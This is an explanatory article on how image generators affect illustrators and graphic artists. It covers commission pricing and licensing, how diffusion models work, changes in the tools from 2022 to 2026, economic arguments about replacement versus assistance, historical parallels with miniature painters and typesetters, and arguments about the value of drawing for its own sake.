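# Effects of Generative Image Tools on Professional Illustrators and Graphic Artists

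## How illustrators earn a living and what image generators do

Illustrators and graphic artists make pictures to order for publishers, newspapers, advertisers, game studios and film companies. Since 2022 they have shared that market with image generators, software that produces or alters a picture from a written instruction or a sample image. The best known are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image functions of chatbots such as ChatGPT. By November 2026 people were making 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Illustrators, economists and software companies disagree about whether these programs take illustrators' work, help with it, or change it for the worse.

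### Who does this work

Book illustrators draw book covers and the pictures inside children's books. Editorial illustrators draw for newspapers and magazines, often one picture per article and within a few days. Advertising illustrators work on campaigns and packaging, and comic artists draw stories page by page. Concept artists draw the characters, places and objects of a game or film before anyone models or films them, so the public rarely sees these drawings. Graphic designers arrange type, pictures and colour into a logo, a poster or a page, and they are often the people who hire the illustrator.

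Book, editorial, advertising and comic artists mostly work freelance, moving from one paid order, or commission, to the next. Most graphic designers are salaried. Some concept artists are studio staff, and others are contractors hired for a single production.

Payroll statistics count jobs, so they don't capture a freelancer's loss of commissions. If an illustrator had forty commissions last year and has twenty-five this year, more than a third of the work has gone, but no employer has dismissed anyone and no vacancy has disappeared. The loss will show up in surveys of illustrators, tax returns, or the order records of online marketplaces. Payroll statistics do record the loss of a staff designer's job. Evidence about the two groups therefore comes from different kinds of source, and a finding about salaried designers may not hold for freelancers who draw book covers.

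### One commission, from brief to licence

To commission a novel's cover, a publisher's art director sends a brief describing the picture wanted, often with a "moodboard" of reference images. The illustrator or an agent then quotes a price, and this stage is normally unpaid. According to IllustrationX's agency guide, *Frequently asked questions*, the price usually depends on the complexity of the brief and a day rate, which ranges from a few hundred to thousands. It is adjusted for the size of the audience and for how long and where the client will use the picture. Simple jobs take hours and large ones take months.

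Paid work begins with roughs, quick sketches that settle what the picture shows and how. The British Association of Illustrators (AOI) drew up a template contract with due dates for roughs, amends and final artwork. At the amends stage, the illustrator redraws to make the changes the client asks for. Hunt, in *advice for new graduate freelance illustrators*, considers one or two rounds of roughs reasonable and warns against clients who will only know what they want when they see it. He notes that asking such clients for more money usually makes them think harder about what they want.

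Once the client approves a rough, the illustrator makes the final art, and changes become expensive. O'Carrigan writes in *how the process works* that he allows minor tweaks at this point, such as a new background colour, but major changes require a new round of roughs and cost extra. He sometimes proposes drawing the lines in ink and colouring them digitally, because this makes late changes possible and still looks hand-drawn.

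Cancellation terms give a rough idea of how the trade values each stage of a commission. In Creative Bloq's *7 must-know tips for illustrators negotiating a book contract*, the AOI's membership manager suggested a "kill fee", the sum a client owes for cancelling, of 25% of the price before the illustrator delivers roughs, 50% after roughs and 100% after final artwork. On a £900 cover, the illustrator would be owed £450 after delivering roughs, before making any part of the picture that readers will see. Kill fees also compensate for other work turned down, so they don't measure labour exactly, but a good part of what the client pays for is deciding what to draw.

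The last item is the licence, which outsiders tend to miss. An illustrator owns the copyright in a picture from the moment of making it. The British Copyright Council's *Illustrations* explains that the illustrator generally keeps the copyright and gives the client permission to use the picture. The AOI's template has spaces for whether that permission is exclusive, which territory it covers and how long it lasts.

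Use moves the price far more than drawing time does. Brighton Illustrators' *Derek Brazell’s Advice on Fees*, an undated account of a talk by an AOI adviser, has these examples:

- £230 to £250 for a picture of up to a quarter page in a mid-circulation magazine
- £800 to £1,000 for the cover of an adult novel
- £6,500 to £7,000 for a large snack company's advertising, in the UK, for up to a year

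The snack company pays at least 26 times what the magazine pays, and the drawing may take no longer.

An illustrator can also keep earning from a licensed picture. Jon Cockley, co-founder of the agency Handsome Frank, told Creative Boom about a cover that a publisher licensed only for a UK hardback. The book sold well, and the illustrator collected further fees for the paperback, the audiobook, and the American, German, Spanish and Polish editions. Under a "work-for-hire" contract, the client would have owned the picture outright and the illustrator would not have received those further fees.

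Many clients do insist on owning the picture. The board-game publisher Stonemaier Games pays artists per illustration, keeps the art, and seldom offers a royalty because its margins are thin. A concept artist on a studio's staff is in a similar position but earns a wage. When a generated picture replaces a commission, the illustrator's loss depends on the contract. Stonemaier's artist loses one payment, while Cockley's illustrator would have lost seven.

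### How a generator turns words into a picture

Most image generators since 2022 have used a method called diffusion. Developers collect a very large number of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2023) points out that they do so without the prior consent of the people who made this material. The training program adds random speckle, or noise, to a picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that only static remains. A neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, receives the noisy picture and its caption and estimates the added noise. The program compares this estimate with the true noise and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times across the whole collection.

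To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards, starting from pure static and the user's instruction. The network uses the instruction to estimate which part of the static is noise, and the program subtracts some of that noise. After a few dozen rounds, a picture remains. Starting from different static gives a different picture, so one instruction can produce any number of variants. Some newer systems, including the image function that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025, build the picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence.

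People often misunderstand how image generators work. Oppenlaender and colleagues surveyed 35 visitors to a university open evening in Finland in 2022, most of them students. Thirteen thought the software searched the web or a database for matching pictures, and eleven thought it mixed or merged existing ones. Only four distinguished between training the system and using it. The sample is tiny, but the misunderstanding matters to the argument over artists' rights. The first Stable Diffusion model was a file of a few gigabytes, trained on roughly two billion pictures. That leaves a byte or two for each, too little to store them all. The model can still produce near copies of pictures that appeared many times in the training set, and every picture in the set influenced the model's parameters to some degree.

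The same process can edit an existing picture. The program adds only a moderate amount of noise and then removes it under a new instruction, which changes the surface details but keeps the composition. The user can also mark a region so that the program changes only that part.

Style fine-tuning means training a finished image generator further on one artist's pictures alone, perhaps a few dozen of them. Often this adjusts only a small add-on set of numbers. The training captions usually include an invented word, and afterwards any instruction containing that word produces new pictures in the artist's style, even of subjects the artist never drew. Where developers publish a model's files, as they did with Stable Diffusion, an amateur can do this on a home computer. Ideogram, a company that sells an image generator, lists custom models among its products. Illustrators can fine-tune a generator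 on their own work, and a former client can also fine-tune one on an illustrator's work.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The image generators of 2022 made striking single pictures but were poor at nearly everything else a commission involves. Lettering came out as gibberish, and a character's face and clothes changed from one picture to the next. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's model at the time, could repaint a marked area, but the new part often didn't match the rest, and rewording the prompt usually produced a different picture. An art director might get a cover by luck, but it was much harder to get the same cover with one detail changed, or a picture book with the same child on every page.

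All three problems have largely gone. In August 2025 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released a generator, free for anyone to download, that sets legible text over several lines and whole paragraphs (Qwen, 2025). Adobe's tools gained character consistency in June 2026, according to May's *Adobe solves one of AI's most maddening problems* (2026). OpenAI's Images 2.6, from November 2026, keeps characters, products and brand details the same through successive edits. Midjourney, long popular for its looks but weak on control, began public tests in August 2026 of an editing model that follows plain-language instructions, changes one region at a time and accepts up to four reference pictures, according to gen-ai.news' *Edit Model for V8* (2026). These abilities closely match the amends stage of a commission, which until recently needed a person.

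Image generators are also now built into the programs that illustrators and designers already use. Adobe sells Photoshop, Illustrator and InDesign, the standard tools for editing photographs, drawing and laying out pages. Subramaniam (2026), in *New Photoshop innovations bring you more choice and control*, describes how Photoshop users can ask for a hat on one person's head while faces and logos outside the masked area stay unchanged, or sketch an arrow on the picture to show where something should go. At its November conference, Adobe (2026) added functions to Firefly, its own generator, that edit a single object or a line of text. Firefly now also offers models from OpenAI and Google. On the same day, Adobe (2026) put an AI agent, a program that carries out several steps on request, into Illustrator and InDesign. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI's image models are now inside Adobe's Firefly*, noted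 that more than 70 Adobe tools are also available inside ChatGPT. Illustrators who avoid generators therefore still encounter them in the software they pay for, and clients who have never opened Photoshop can make some of the same changes from a chat window.

Generated pictures cost far less than anything in Brazell's talk. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges developers $30 per million tokens, the units in which it meters picture output. At that rate, a picture of 5,000 tokens would cost 15 cents. The faster version of the model can return a low-quality picture in six seconds, and both versions can produce vector files, the format for logos and icons, which designers can enlarge without blur. OpenAI charges the same whether the picture is used on a birthday card or in a national campaign, whereas illustrators base their prices on how a picture will be used.

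### The trade before 2022

Many illustrators were already badly paid before image generators arrived. An illustrator living on quarter-page magazine pictures at £240 each would have to sell 100 a year, about two a week, to take in £24,000 before tax, materials and an agent's share. Unlike Cockley's, some licences paid only once. The cover price in Brazell's talk was a flat fee for use across the UK and Commonwealth for as long as copyright lasts.

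Stock libraries had also taken some work from illustrators. They sell licences to existing pictures to any number of buyers, and from the 2000s subscription sites brought the price of one picture down to a few dollars or less. AIGA (2024), the American design association, says in its guide that stock is convenient but that many regard it as a last resort. Buyers with small budgets and generic needs had an alternative to commissioning long before image generators.

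Some illustrators date the decline to the 1990s. In the comments under The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025*, one veteran recalled that by 1995 advertising agencies were giving the work to salaried art directors with drawing software, and that the thick directories where illustrators advertised then disappeared. Another had taught comics publishers to colour pages in Photoshop, and the publishers then hired beginners at a third of the cost. Others in the thread did well with the same software for thirty years. These are the memories of a few people with long careers, so they can't establish how much work freelancers lost. They do show that some of it moved to people already on the payroll, and image generators make that shift possible again.

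The article covers an annual survey by the illustration site Hireillo, with answers from 1,500 illustrators worldwide and data from 2018 to 2024. Median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but fell for part-timers, and more respondents took jobs outside illustration to get by. Darren Di Lieto, who wrote the survey report, still saw strong demand in children's publishing. Because the data cover years before and after 2022, the fall in part-timers' income can't be entirely due to image generators or entirely due to an older decline. Estimating the effect of generators requires a comparison group or data that start well before they arrived.

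People who study or work in illustration hold three views on how image generators affect it. Some think generators replace illustrators, because buyers who would have commissioned a picture now make it themselves. Others think generators assist illustrators, who keep their jobs and produce more or better work. Still others think people lose something even where jobs and incomes survive, because making a picture with one's own hand and judgement has value apart from the finished picture.

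## The economic arguments for replacement and for assistance

Economists distinguish two ways a machine can affect a worker. It is a substitute if buyers can use it in place of the worker, and a complement if it makes the worker's own contribution more valuable. An image generator is a substitute when an art director types the brief for a cover into ChatGPT instead of hiring an illustrator, and a complement when an illustrator uses it to colour a drawing. People who expect replacement and people who expect assistance disagree about which use will prevail and who will keep the money the programs save.

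### The case for replacement

Ortiz (2023), a concept artist whose designs include Marvel's Doctor Strange, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* that "No human being can outcompete a Generative AI model". She pointed to economies of scale, since the model costs little to run and produces an enormous volume of pictures that are "good enough". Illustrators can't compete by cutting their prices, because nobody can live on a few cents a picture. Ortiz also rejected the comparison with Photoshop, 3D software and cameras, because they don't depend on other people's pictures to make new ones. She said some of her peers had already lost their jobs and others had kept theirs with fewer duties and lower pay, but she didn't predict that every artist would lose a job outright.

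Trade bodies make much the same argument. In Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, Rachel Hill, who runs the Association of Illustrators, complains that creators are "pushed into competition with systems built on their own intellectual property". Ware (2025) reports that organisations representing more than 100,000 artists, illustrators and photographers made the same complaint in a joint statement. In The Bookseller, a writer and illustrator who thinks illustrators already rank low in the trade asked publishers to promise not to replace them.

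Hohnstadt, who has run his own illustration studio for thirty years and uses image generators, makes a more specific forecast in *Is AI Killing Illustration?* He expects generators to take over stock illustration, simple backgrounds, cheap colouring books and anything that copies a popular trend. He also expects to lose the clients with almost no budget, such as bloggers, self-published authors and small businesses that want a logo. "Basically the Fiverr crowd is moving to AI," he writes, referring to a marketplace known for cheap freelance work. He thinks beginners will suffer most because they used to learn the trade on these jobs.

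### The case for assistance

Ben Brooks of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said at the same hearing as Ortiz that "smartphones didn't destroy photography, and word processors didn't diminish literature", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024). He argued that cheaper tools brought new demand, new markets and new creators, and that people may come to pay a premium for human-made art. David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, accepted in 2022 that some companies would drop artists to save money, but he told Forbes that those companies would "fail in the market" because artists who used the tools would make better pictures, 80 Level reported. According to DesignTAXI's *Midjourney Creator Admits ‘Hundred Million’ Unauthorized Images Were Fed To AI*, he thought generators might raise artists' pay.

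Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been more guarded. In 2022 he presented DALL-E 2 mainly as a help to illustrators, but The Decoder noted his remark that it could also make a "complete work". In April 2025 he expected some jobs to "totally go away", though he thought AI would mostly make people more productive. Sonali (2025), in *AI to take away creative jobs?*, reports his view that expectations for website design would rise and that demand might increase. Much of the economic argument for assistance depends on whether demand does increase.

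Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026) describes its findings as "redistribution rather than replacement". In its surveys and interviews, creative workers used AI mostly for brainstorming at the start of a job and retouching at the end. More of their remaining work lay in choosing, directing and dealing with clients. However, some respondents had fewer social media pictures to make because clients were now making their own, and 46% of the US professionals were likely to call AI a threat to their profession. Adobe sells AI tools, as do Stability AI, Midjourney and OpenAI, but some artists who don't sell them agree with its view. Some artists at the illustration agency Jacky Winter want no part in AI, while others say it saves them hours of tedious work.

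*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) gives a reason to doubt that automating part of a job destroys the job. Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census through to 2010. Many had disappeared, mostly because people no longer wanted the service, and he could attribute the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. In other occupations affected by automation, machines took over only some tasks. Bessen concedes that partial automation can still cut employment if buyers do not want much more of the cheaper product, or if another occupation uses the machine to take over the work.

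### One book cover under both arguments

Suppose a publisher pays an illustrator £800 for a cover that takes 20 hours: 2 for research, 5 for roughs, 10 for final art and 3 for revisions. That is £40 an hour, a realistic rate. Scott's *The 21% Who Feel Paid, and What They Have in Common*, a second-hand summary of a survey of 380 illustrators, gives a median UK day rate of £350, or about £44 an hour over an eight-hour day.

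The illustrator now starts using a generator. Research still takes 2 hours, but roughs take 2, final art 3 and revisions 1, so the cover takes 8 hours. The illustrator's earnings depend on the fee. The last two rows below show what happens if the publisher makes the picture itself, or makes it and then pays the illustrator to repair it.

| Arrangement | Fee | Hours | Earnings per hour | Jobs needed to earn £800 | Hours those jobs take |
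|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | £800 | 20 | £40 | 1 | 20 |
| With the tool, same fee | £800 | 8 | £100 | 1 | 8 |
| With the tool, half the fee | £400 | 8 | £50 | 2 | 16 |
| With the tool, lower fee | £250 | 8 | £31.25 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| Publisher makes the picture | £0 | 0 | none | none available | none |
| Illustrator repairs a generated picture | £120 | 4 | £30 | 6.7 | 26.7 |

At any fee above £320 the illustrator earns more per hour than before, but may still earn less overall. At £400 the hourly rate is a quarter higher, but an illustrator with the same number of clients takes home half as much and has 12 spare hours per cover. The argument for assistance therefore depends on either the fee staying near £800 or new commissions filling those hours.

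Competition between illustrators pushes the fee down. If everyone can make a cover in 8 hours, somebody willing to work for £40 an hour will offer to do it for £320. The illustrator is then back at the old hourly rate, and the publisher keeps the whole saving. An illustrator can resist this if the publisher wants their particular style, or if both sides treat the fee as payment for use, as illustrators' licences have long encouraged. According to Scott, about half of the surveyed illustrators charge by the project and few charge by the day, so those who charge by the project would at first keep the time they save. Their fees may fall at the next negotiation, especially once clients know how quickly the work goes.

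D&AD's *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026), a study of 197 creative leaders by a design and advertising association, found that 70% of agencies had not changed what they charge although AI had made the work faster. D&AD concludes that "The efficiency gain has transferred to clients." An agency that charges the same fee for less work should keep the gain itself. Clients could still benefit if agencies bill by the hour, or if they now deliver more for the same money, such as twice as many versions of an £800 cover, which is in effect a price cut.

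The 8-hour estimate for the cover is also optimistic, since it means 150% more output per hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports typical productivity gains from AI of 20% to 60% in controlled studies and 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments, across many kinds of task. With a 30% gain, the cover would take a little over 15 hours, and the illustrator would earn less than £40 an hour on any fee below about £615. If the fee were cut to £400, they would earn £26 an hour.

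Unpaid work reduces the benefit further. Each commission needs emails, a quotation and an invoice, and the generator doesn't necessarily shorten any of these. If they take 3 hours per job, the original cover pays £34.78 an hour and the £400 cover pays £36.36. Most of the gain in hourly earnings disappears because the illustrator has to find and manage two clients instead of one.

A publisher can benefit from generating its own cover even if the picture is worse than an illustrator's. Suppose an illustrator would charge £800, and an art director paid £25 an hour could generate a cover in 3 hours. The publisher would save £725, so the generated cover is the better deal unless the publisher expects it to cost more than that in lost sales or embarrassment. Bessen discusses a similar case, the airline check-in kiosk, which shifts work from staff to passengers and may not reduce total labour. Ticket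 agents lose that work even if total labour stays the same.

The repair job pays only modestly less per hour, at £30, but it brings in £680 less than the commission, so the illustrator needs nearly seven repairs to earn £800. Repair work might pay better than this. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that fixed budgets were about 52% higher in AI-related job postings than in other postings of the same category and month. The study counts improving AI output as AI-related work, but it also counts building chatbots and connecting AI to other software, so the figure doesn't show what a publisher pays an illustrator to correct an AI-generated image.

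### Whether cheaper pictures bring enough commissions

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to price. If the elasticity is *e*, halving the fee multiplies the number of commissions by 2 to the power *e*, and illustrators' total income by 2 to the power *e* − 1. At an elasticity of 1, commissions double and income stays the same. At 0.5, illustrators get 41% more commissions and lose 29% of their income. At 1.5, they get 2.8 times as many commissions and earn 41% more.

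Steady total income isn't enough to keep every illustrator in work. If an image tool cuts the time for a cover from 20 hours to 8 and commissions double, two covers take 16 hours where one used to take 20. Four illustrators can then do all the work that five would have shared. If total income stays the same, each of the four earns a quarter more, and the fifth has no work. Commissions must rise to two and a half times their old number to keep total hours the same.

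Cloth is a good historical example of elastic demand. In a magazine article, Bessen (2015) describes how power looms removed 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the 19th century, while the number of factory weavers increased because cloth became much cheaper and people bought far more of it. Bessen's 2018 paper *AI and Jobs* finds that demand for textiles, steel and cars was very elastic at first, so employment grew, but later became inelastic, so further automation cut jobs. Once a household has a full wardrobe, for example, it mostly doesn't buy more shirts when they get cheaper.

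Demand for book covers is probably inelastic. A book needs one cover, or a few if it sells abroad, and saving £400 on the cover cuts the cost of publishing it only slightly, so few publishers would bring out twice as many novels as a result. Demand for other kinds of picture has more room to grow. Most adult novels have no pictures inside them and most small magazines can't afford a drawing for each article, but the publishers of both might commission some if the price fell far enough. Altman makes a similar point about software in Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026). His example is a computer game that someone made with a new OpenAI model. Perhaps only a few thousand people would enjoy it, and nobody could have justified paying to make such a game before.

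However, the person who made that game did not need to hire an artist. More demand for pictures helps illustrators only if buyers still need illustrators to make them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states both conditions. Demand for the work has to be price-elastic, and technology has to be a poor substitute for the worker. The paper expresses the second condition as an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is below 1 and describes how easily one input can replace the other. Its example of an occupation where substitution is hard uses ρ = −1, which gives an elasticity of 0.5. If technology and labour have equal weight there, even unlimited technology can at most double what the same workers produce, because the human part of the work still limits output.

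The £800 cover can work in the same way. If a generator made the final art instantly but the illustrator still had to do the research, the roughs and the revisions, each cover would take 10 hours. Twenty hours would yield two covers however good the generator became, so the illustrator's work would be a strong complement to the generator. If the art director can also do without the illustrator's roughs, nothing limits production and extra demand goes to the generator. Cheaper pictures would bring many new buyers mostly in the segments on Hohnstadt's list, which have small budgets and modest requirements, and these buyers are the most likely to make the pictures themselves.

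Hohnstadt also gives evidence on the other side. In one year, four clients came to him after failing to get what they wanted from a generator. He attributes their trouble partly to faults such as characters that change from page to page and generators that can't make simple revisions. Toolmakers have since largely fixed both, so clients like these may not keep coming. His other reasons don't depend on these faults. For example, a client who asks for something "more friendly" may not know what that means until an illustrator suggests it.

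*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites earlier findings that demand falls in occupations AI tends to automate and rises in occupations it tends to augment. This distinction is hard to apply to illustrators because one commission contains tasks of both kinds.

### How illustrators can lose income while keeping the work

Clients can benefit from image generators without using them, because having the option lowers the most they should pay an illustrator. Before 2022, a publisher that disliked an £800 quotation could look for another illustrator or buy a stock picture. Now it can also make a cover for about £75 of staff time. If it thinks the generated cover would be worth £500 less to the book, it should refuse to pay the illustrator more than £575. An illustrator with no better offer accepts, spends the usual 20 hours and earns £28.75 an hour instead of £40. The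 illustrator has lost income without using a generator, and a count of commissions would not show the loss because the commission went ahead. Illustrators with other clients waiting are better able to refuse the lower fee.

Fees have fallen for some illustrators. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, Lisa Sheehan recalls that covers paid around £450 fifteen years earlier and says she now receives some offers of £350, roughly half as much after inflation. But that period began well before image generators, and Sheehan is busier than ever, so the threat of replacement can't be the whole reason for the drop. Another illustrator in the article, Paul Ryding, reports the best year of his 25 in the trade and says he won work by stressing that his pictures are handmade. These are individual experiences, and illustrators with good news may have been more willing to answer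 the magazine's question.

A large volume of generated images can also hurt illustrators by making them hard to find. Zhang and Zhang (2026) model this effect in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*. In their model, a buyer's benefit from a purchase is θ*q* − *p* − β ln(1 + η*D*), where *q* is the quality of the work, θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, *p* is the price and *D* is the volume of AI content on the market. The last term is the effort of searching through that content, and β and η set how much it reduces the benefit. Buyers who want human work face this effort too, and if it grows large enough, some of them buy nothing.

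Zhang and Zhang also assume that AI is cheap up to a certain quality and can't go beyond it. In their model, AI takes over the low end of the market, and human work just above the ceiling disappears because its extra quality doesn't justify its extra cost. Only people well above the ceiling survive. This fits the contrast between Ryding, who is busy, and beginners, who are struggling. But the model can't predict how many illustrators will be left, because Zhang and Zhang simulated 50 creators, 3 AI models and 1,000 consumers under settings they chose so that some creators survive and some don't. The model also keeps the ceiling fixed, while real generators have improved a good deal since 2022. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) did find that illustrators on the Japanese art site Pixiv cut their uploads more where they faced more AI pictures of the same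 characters.

Another complaint is that companies trained generators on artists' pictures without paying. Ortiz put the size of one widely used training collection at 5.8 billion pairs of pictures and text. If AI companies had to pay a billion dollars, divided equally among those pairs, each picture would earn about 17 cents, and an illustrator with 500 pictures in the collection would receive $86. Professional work may deserve more than the average web picture, but even a hundred times as much would be a single payment of $8,600 to someone whose commissions may be disappearing permanently. Payment for training could be fair and still do little to make up for lost work.

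Payment would matter more where a client fine-tunes a generator on one artist's pictures, because that artist could charge close to the value of the commissions they would lose. Payment for general training might mainly raise the price of generators, if companies had to pass on the cost. So far illustrators have received little money for either use. The Association of Photographers, in a statement with other British visual artists' bodies, says that AI companies have signed far fewer licensing agreements for pictures than for other media, and that owners of image rights have gained nothing of value from the existing ones. Whether the companies needed permission is a separate legal question. Illustrators would face competition either way, since a generator trained only on licensed pictures can undercut them just as well.

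### People who could never afford a picture

The Prindle Institute (2025) quotes Altman as acknowledging that image generation must be "a little bit of a bummer" for artists, but he considers it a large net gain for society because it gives more people the means to create. In an open letter to the US Congress, published in Creative Commons' *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023), a group of artists who use AI similarly argued that careers in art have traditionally been open to people with money, able bodies and the right connections, and that generators lower these barriers. They also conceded that large corporations too often use technology to exploit artists' labour.

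This argument is hard to fault when the user would never have hired anyone. If a parent makes a picture of a dragon for a child's birthday and would have paid at most £30 for it, the family gains up to £30 and no illustrator loses anything. A great many pictures must be of this kind. In Chin and colleagues' sample, art and illustration accounted for 5.9% of ChatGPT conversations but only 1.1% of job postings on Upwork. The two datasets don't follow the same people, so they can't show how many ChatGPT users would otherwise have paid someone.

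If the publisher makes its own cover picture, by contrast, it saves £725 and the illustrator loses £800. If the illustrator can spend the 20 hours this frees on other work at £15 an hour, the loss falls to £500. An economist would find a net gain of £225 and call the change efficient, but the illustrator is still £500 worse off and the publisher has no reason to share its saving. The arguments from access and from replacement can therefore both be right, because different people gain and lose.

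The two groups also overlap. Some people who "could never afford" an £800 cover used to pay students and beginners £60 for one. When a self-published author makes a cover for free instead, the author gains a little, but a beginner loses the kind of job on which illustrators learn to handle clients.

### What happened to miniature painters and typesetters

Arguments from history usually describe how a whole field fared, as Brooks's does for photography, but the people already working in that field may have fared very differently.

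Before photography, people who wanted a small portrait to carry or wear bought a miniature, often painted in watercolour on ivory. Louis Daguerre's photographic process became public in 1839, and within a generation the miniature trade had largely collapsed. The critic Walter Benjamin wrote in 1931 that most miniaturists had already become professional photographers by 1840. That date must be too early, since the first portrait studios opened only in 1840 and 1841, but a number of miniaturists did become photographers, and others coloured photographs by hand. Photography let far more people afford a portrait. Demand was highly elastic, and most of it went to the new trade.

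Hohnstadt is encouraged by what painters did after photography arrived, beginning with Impressionism, though he admits that almost nobody now makes a living from painted portraits. However, most of the painters who prospered were not the ones who had lost their trade. A miniaturist who was fifty in 1840, the year Claude Monet was born, would have gained nothing from Impressionism.

Early photography also favoured established artists in a way that image generators do not, because it required equipment, chemicals and practice. Customers still had to visit a professional, so a miniaturist who took up the camera could keep them. Amateurs could not easily take their own portraits until Kodak began selling a simple camera in 1888. Illustrators' clients could use image generators themselves from the start.

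Desktop publishing, the use of personal computers to lay out pages, is a closer comparison. Until the 1980s, graphic designers drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who set the type and pasted up the page. The designers then marked corrections and sent the page back. With the new software, designers could make corrections on screen, and it became simpler for them to do all the work themselves. Typesetters' jobs declined and designers' jobs increased. Bessen describes this in a 2016 paper as one occupation using computers to take over the work of another.

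New jobs elsewhere may have roughly offset the jobs lost in printing. WhatTheyThink, a news site for the printing trade, compared a loss of 230,000 print workers over ten years with 250,000 new workers in industries that create content, but gave no evidence that the new workers were former print workers. A typesetter in his fifties could not simply become a designer, and the new jobs may have been in other cities.

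The software also created a new occupation, the desktop publisher, who prepared pages on a computer for printing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 34,280 of them in the United States in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, and 7,090 in May 2020, a fall of 79%. Knowing how to use the new tool gave people work until it became easy enough for everyone else in the office to use. Illustrators who plan to make a living by operating image generators for clients may face the same decline.

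Designers benefited overall, but unevenly. The number of designers and the amount of design work grew, yet Bessen found in 2015 that the median designer's wage had been stagnant for thirty years, while the top 10% earned six-figure salaries or high hourly rates. He blames schools and employers for failing to teach new skills as the technology kept changing.

In this comparison, an art director with an image generator resembles the designer of the 1980s, and the illustrator risks ending up like the typesetter. The comparison is imperfect because typesetters carried out someone else's layout, while illustrators usually decide what to draw. An art director who takes over the final art and revisions may still want to pay for an idea. In the £800 commission, research and roughs took 7 of the 20 hours, which would come to £280 at the old rate.

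## The argument that making pictures matters for its own sake

People who argue over whether image generators replace or assist illustrators mostly focus on commissions and money, but a complaint that became popular in 2024 was about wanting to do the creative work oneself. On 29 March that year, the science-fiction and fantasy writer Joanna Maciejewska posted that the biggest problem with pushing AI into everything was the direction. De Vries, a Dutch web accessibility specialist, quotes her as wanting AI to do her "laundry and dishes" so that she could do art and writing, not the other way round. According to Upworthy, the post had nearly 3 million views in less than a week.

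The remark is a wish about which jobs machines should do. Nobody has to give up drawing because a generator exists, so it takes a longer argument to show that illustrators lose something besides income:

1. Drawing is good for the person who does it, because it brings skill, absorption and achievement.
2. Most people who draw well rely on paid work for the time, the standards and the public that make this possible.
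3. When a generator makes the picture, the illustrator stops drawing and instead specifies, chooses and repairs.
4. So illustrators lose something even if their pay does not fall.

### What drawing does for the person who draws

In *Signs of Change*, an 1888 collection of his lectures, the Victorian designer William Morris denied that all labour is good for people. He thought worthwhile work gives the worker hope of rest, of a useful product and of pleasure in the work itself, and he compared any other kind to slavery. He wanted machines to shorten the time people spent on unattractive work, much as Maciejewska wants AI to do the dishes, but he complained that in practice they turned skilled workers into unskilled ones and made their jobs less secure.

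In *The Troubled Craftsman*, an extract from a 2008 book, the sociologist Richard Sennett (2017) explains where the pleasure comes from. He defines craftsmen as people dedicated to good work for its own sake, including laboratory technicians and orchestral conductors as well as carpenters. By a common measure, it takes about 10,000 hours to become a master. Beginners struggle to get things to work at all, while skilled people can think about the problem itself, and Sennett believes they learn to do this by repeating the same actions. He quotes a young architect who, when software was replacing hand drawing in architecture schools, said that tracing and retracing a site fixed it in her mind in a way the computer did not. Illustrators learn in a similar way, as when someone draws a horse's leg wrong five times and finds out how it carries weight. Sennett relies here on the testimony of a few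 architects, which gives good reason to think that drawing teaches people to see but doesn't show how much.

In 2021, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed four tests of achievement, which Scripter (2024) sets out in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*. The tests are how valuable the result is, how far the person brought it about, how much effort and time it took, and whether the person did it voluntarily. When a machine takes over the difficult part of a job, workers may lose the chance to achieve something, which Danaher and Nyholm call an "achievement gap". If a generator cuts the work on the £800 book cover from 20 hours to 8, the publisher may get just as good a cover, but by these tests the illustrator has achieved less, having done less to bring it about.

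One objection is that commercial illustration was never this sort of free craft. The client chooses the subject, size and deadline, and can ask for changes. Spending a day drawing forty icons for an insurance website has little in common with the work of Sennett's carpenter. Morris himself thought that art could not result from outside compulsion, a standard that would exclude much packaging illustration.

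Illustrators who work to a client's brief have less to lose when a program takes over the drawing, but they still lose something. A brief for a novel's cover may call for a woman on a beach at dusk, and the illustrator still decides how she stands, where the light falls and how thick the lines are. Portrait painters and stonemasons also worked to order and took pride in the result. Someone who draws icons all day probably loses little of value if a program takes over, while a picture-book illustrator may lose most of what made the job attractive.

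### Whether drawing at home can replace drawing at work

Illustrators could also keep drawing in their spare time, just as people still play chess although computers have beaten the best players since 1997. Danaher and Nyholm themselves consider whether people could find meaning outside work as jobs change. Someone who draws only for pleasure doesn't have to change a picture to suit an art director or a marketing department.

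However, a hobby provides far fewer hours. An illustrator who draws for 25 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, would draw for 1,150 hours a year and reach Sennett's 10,000 hours in under nine years. An amateur with a full-time job who draws for three hours a week would manage about 150 hours a year and need about 67 years. Ten thousand hours is only a rule of thumb, but an amateur who needed half as many would still take more than thirty years.

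Paid work also brings criticism that friends rarely offer. When an art director rejects a rough because nobody will understand it, the illustrator learns from it, however annoying the rejection is. Once the book is on sale, thousands of strangers see the picture. Amateurs can get some of this criticism and exposure from classes and online groups.

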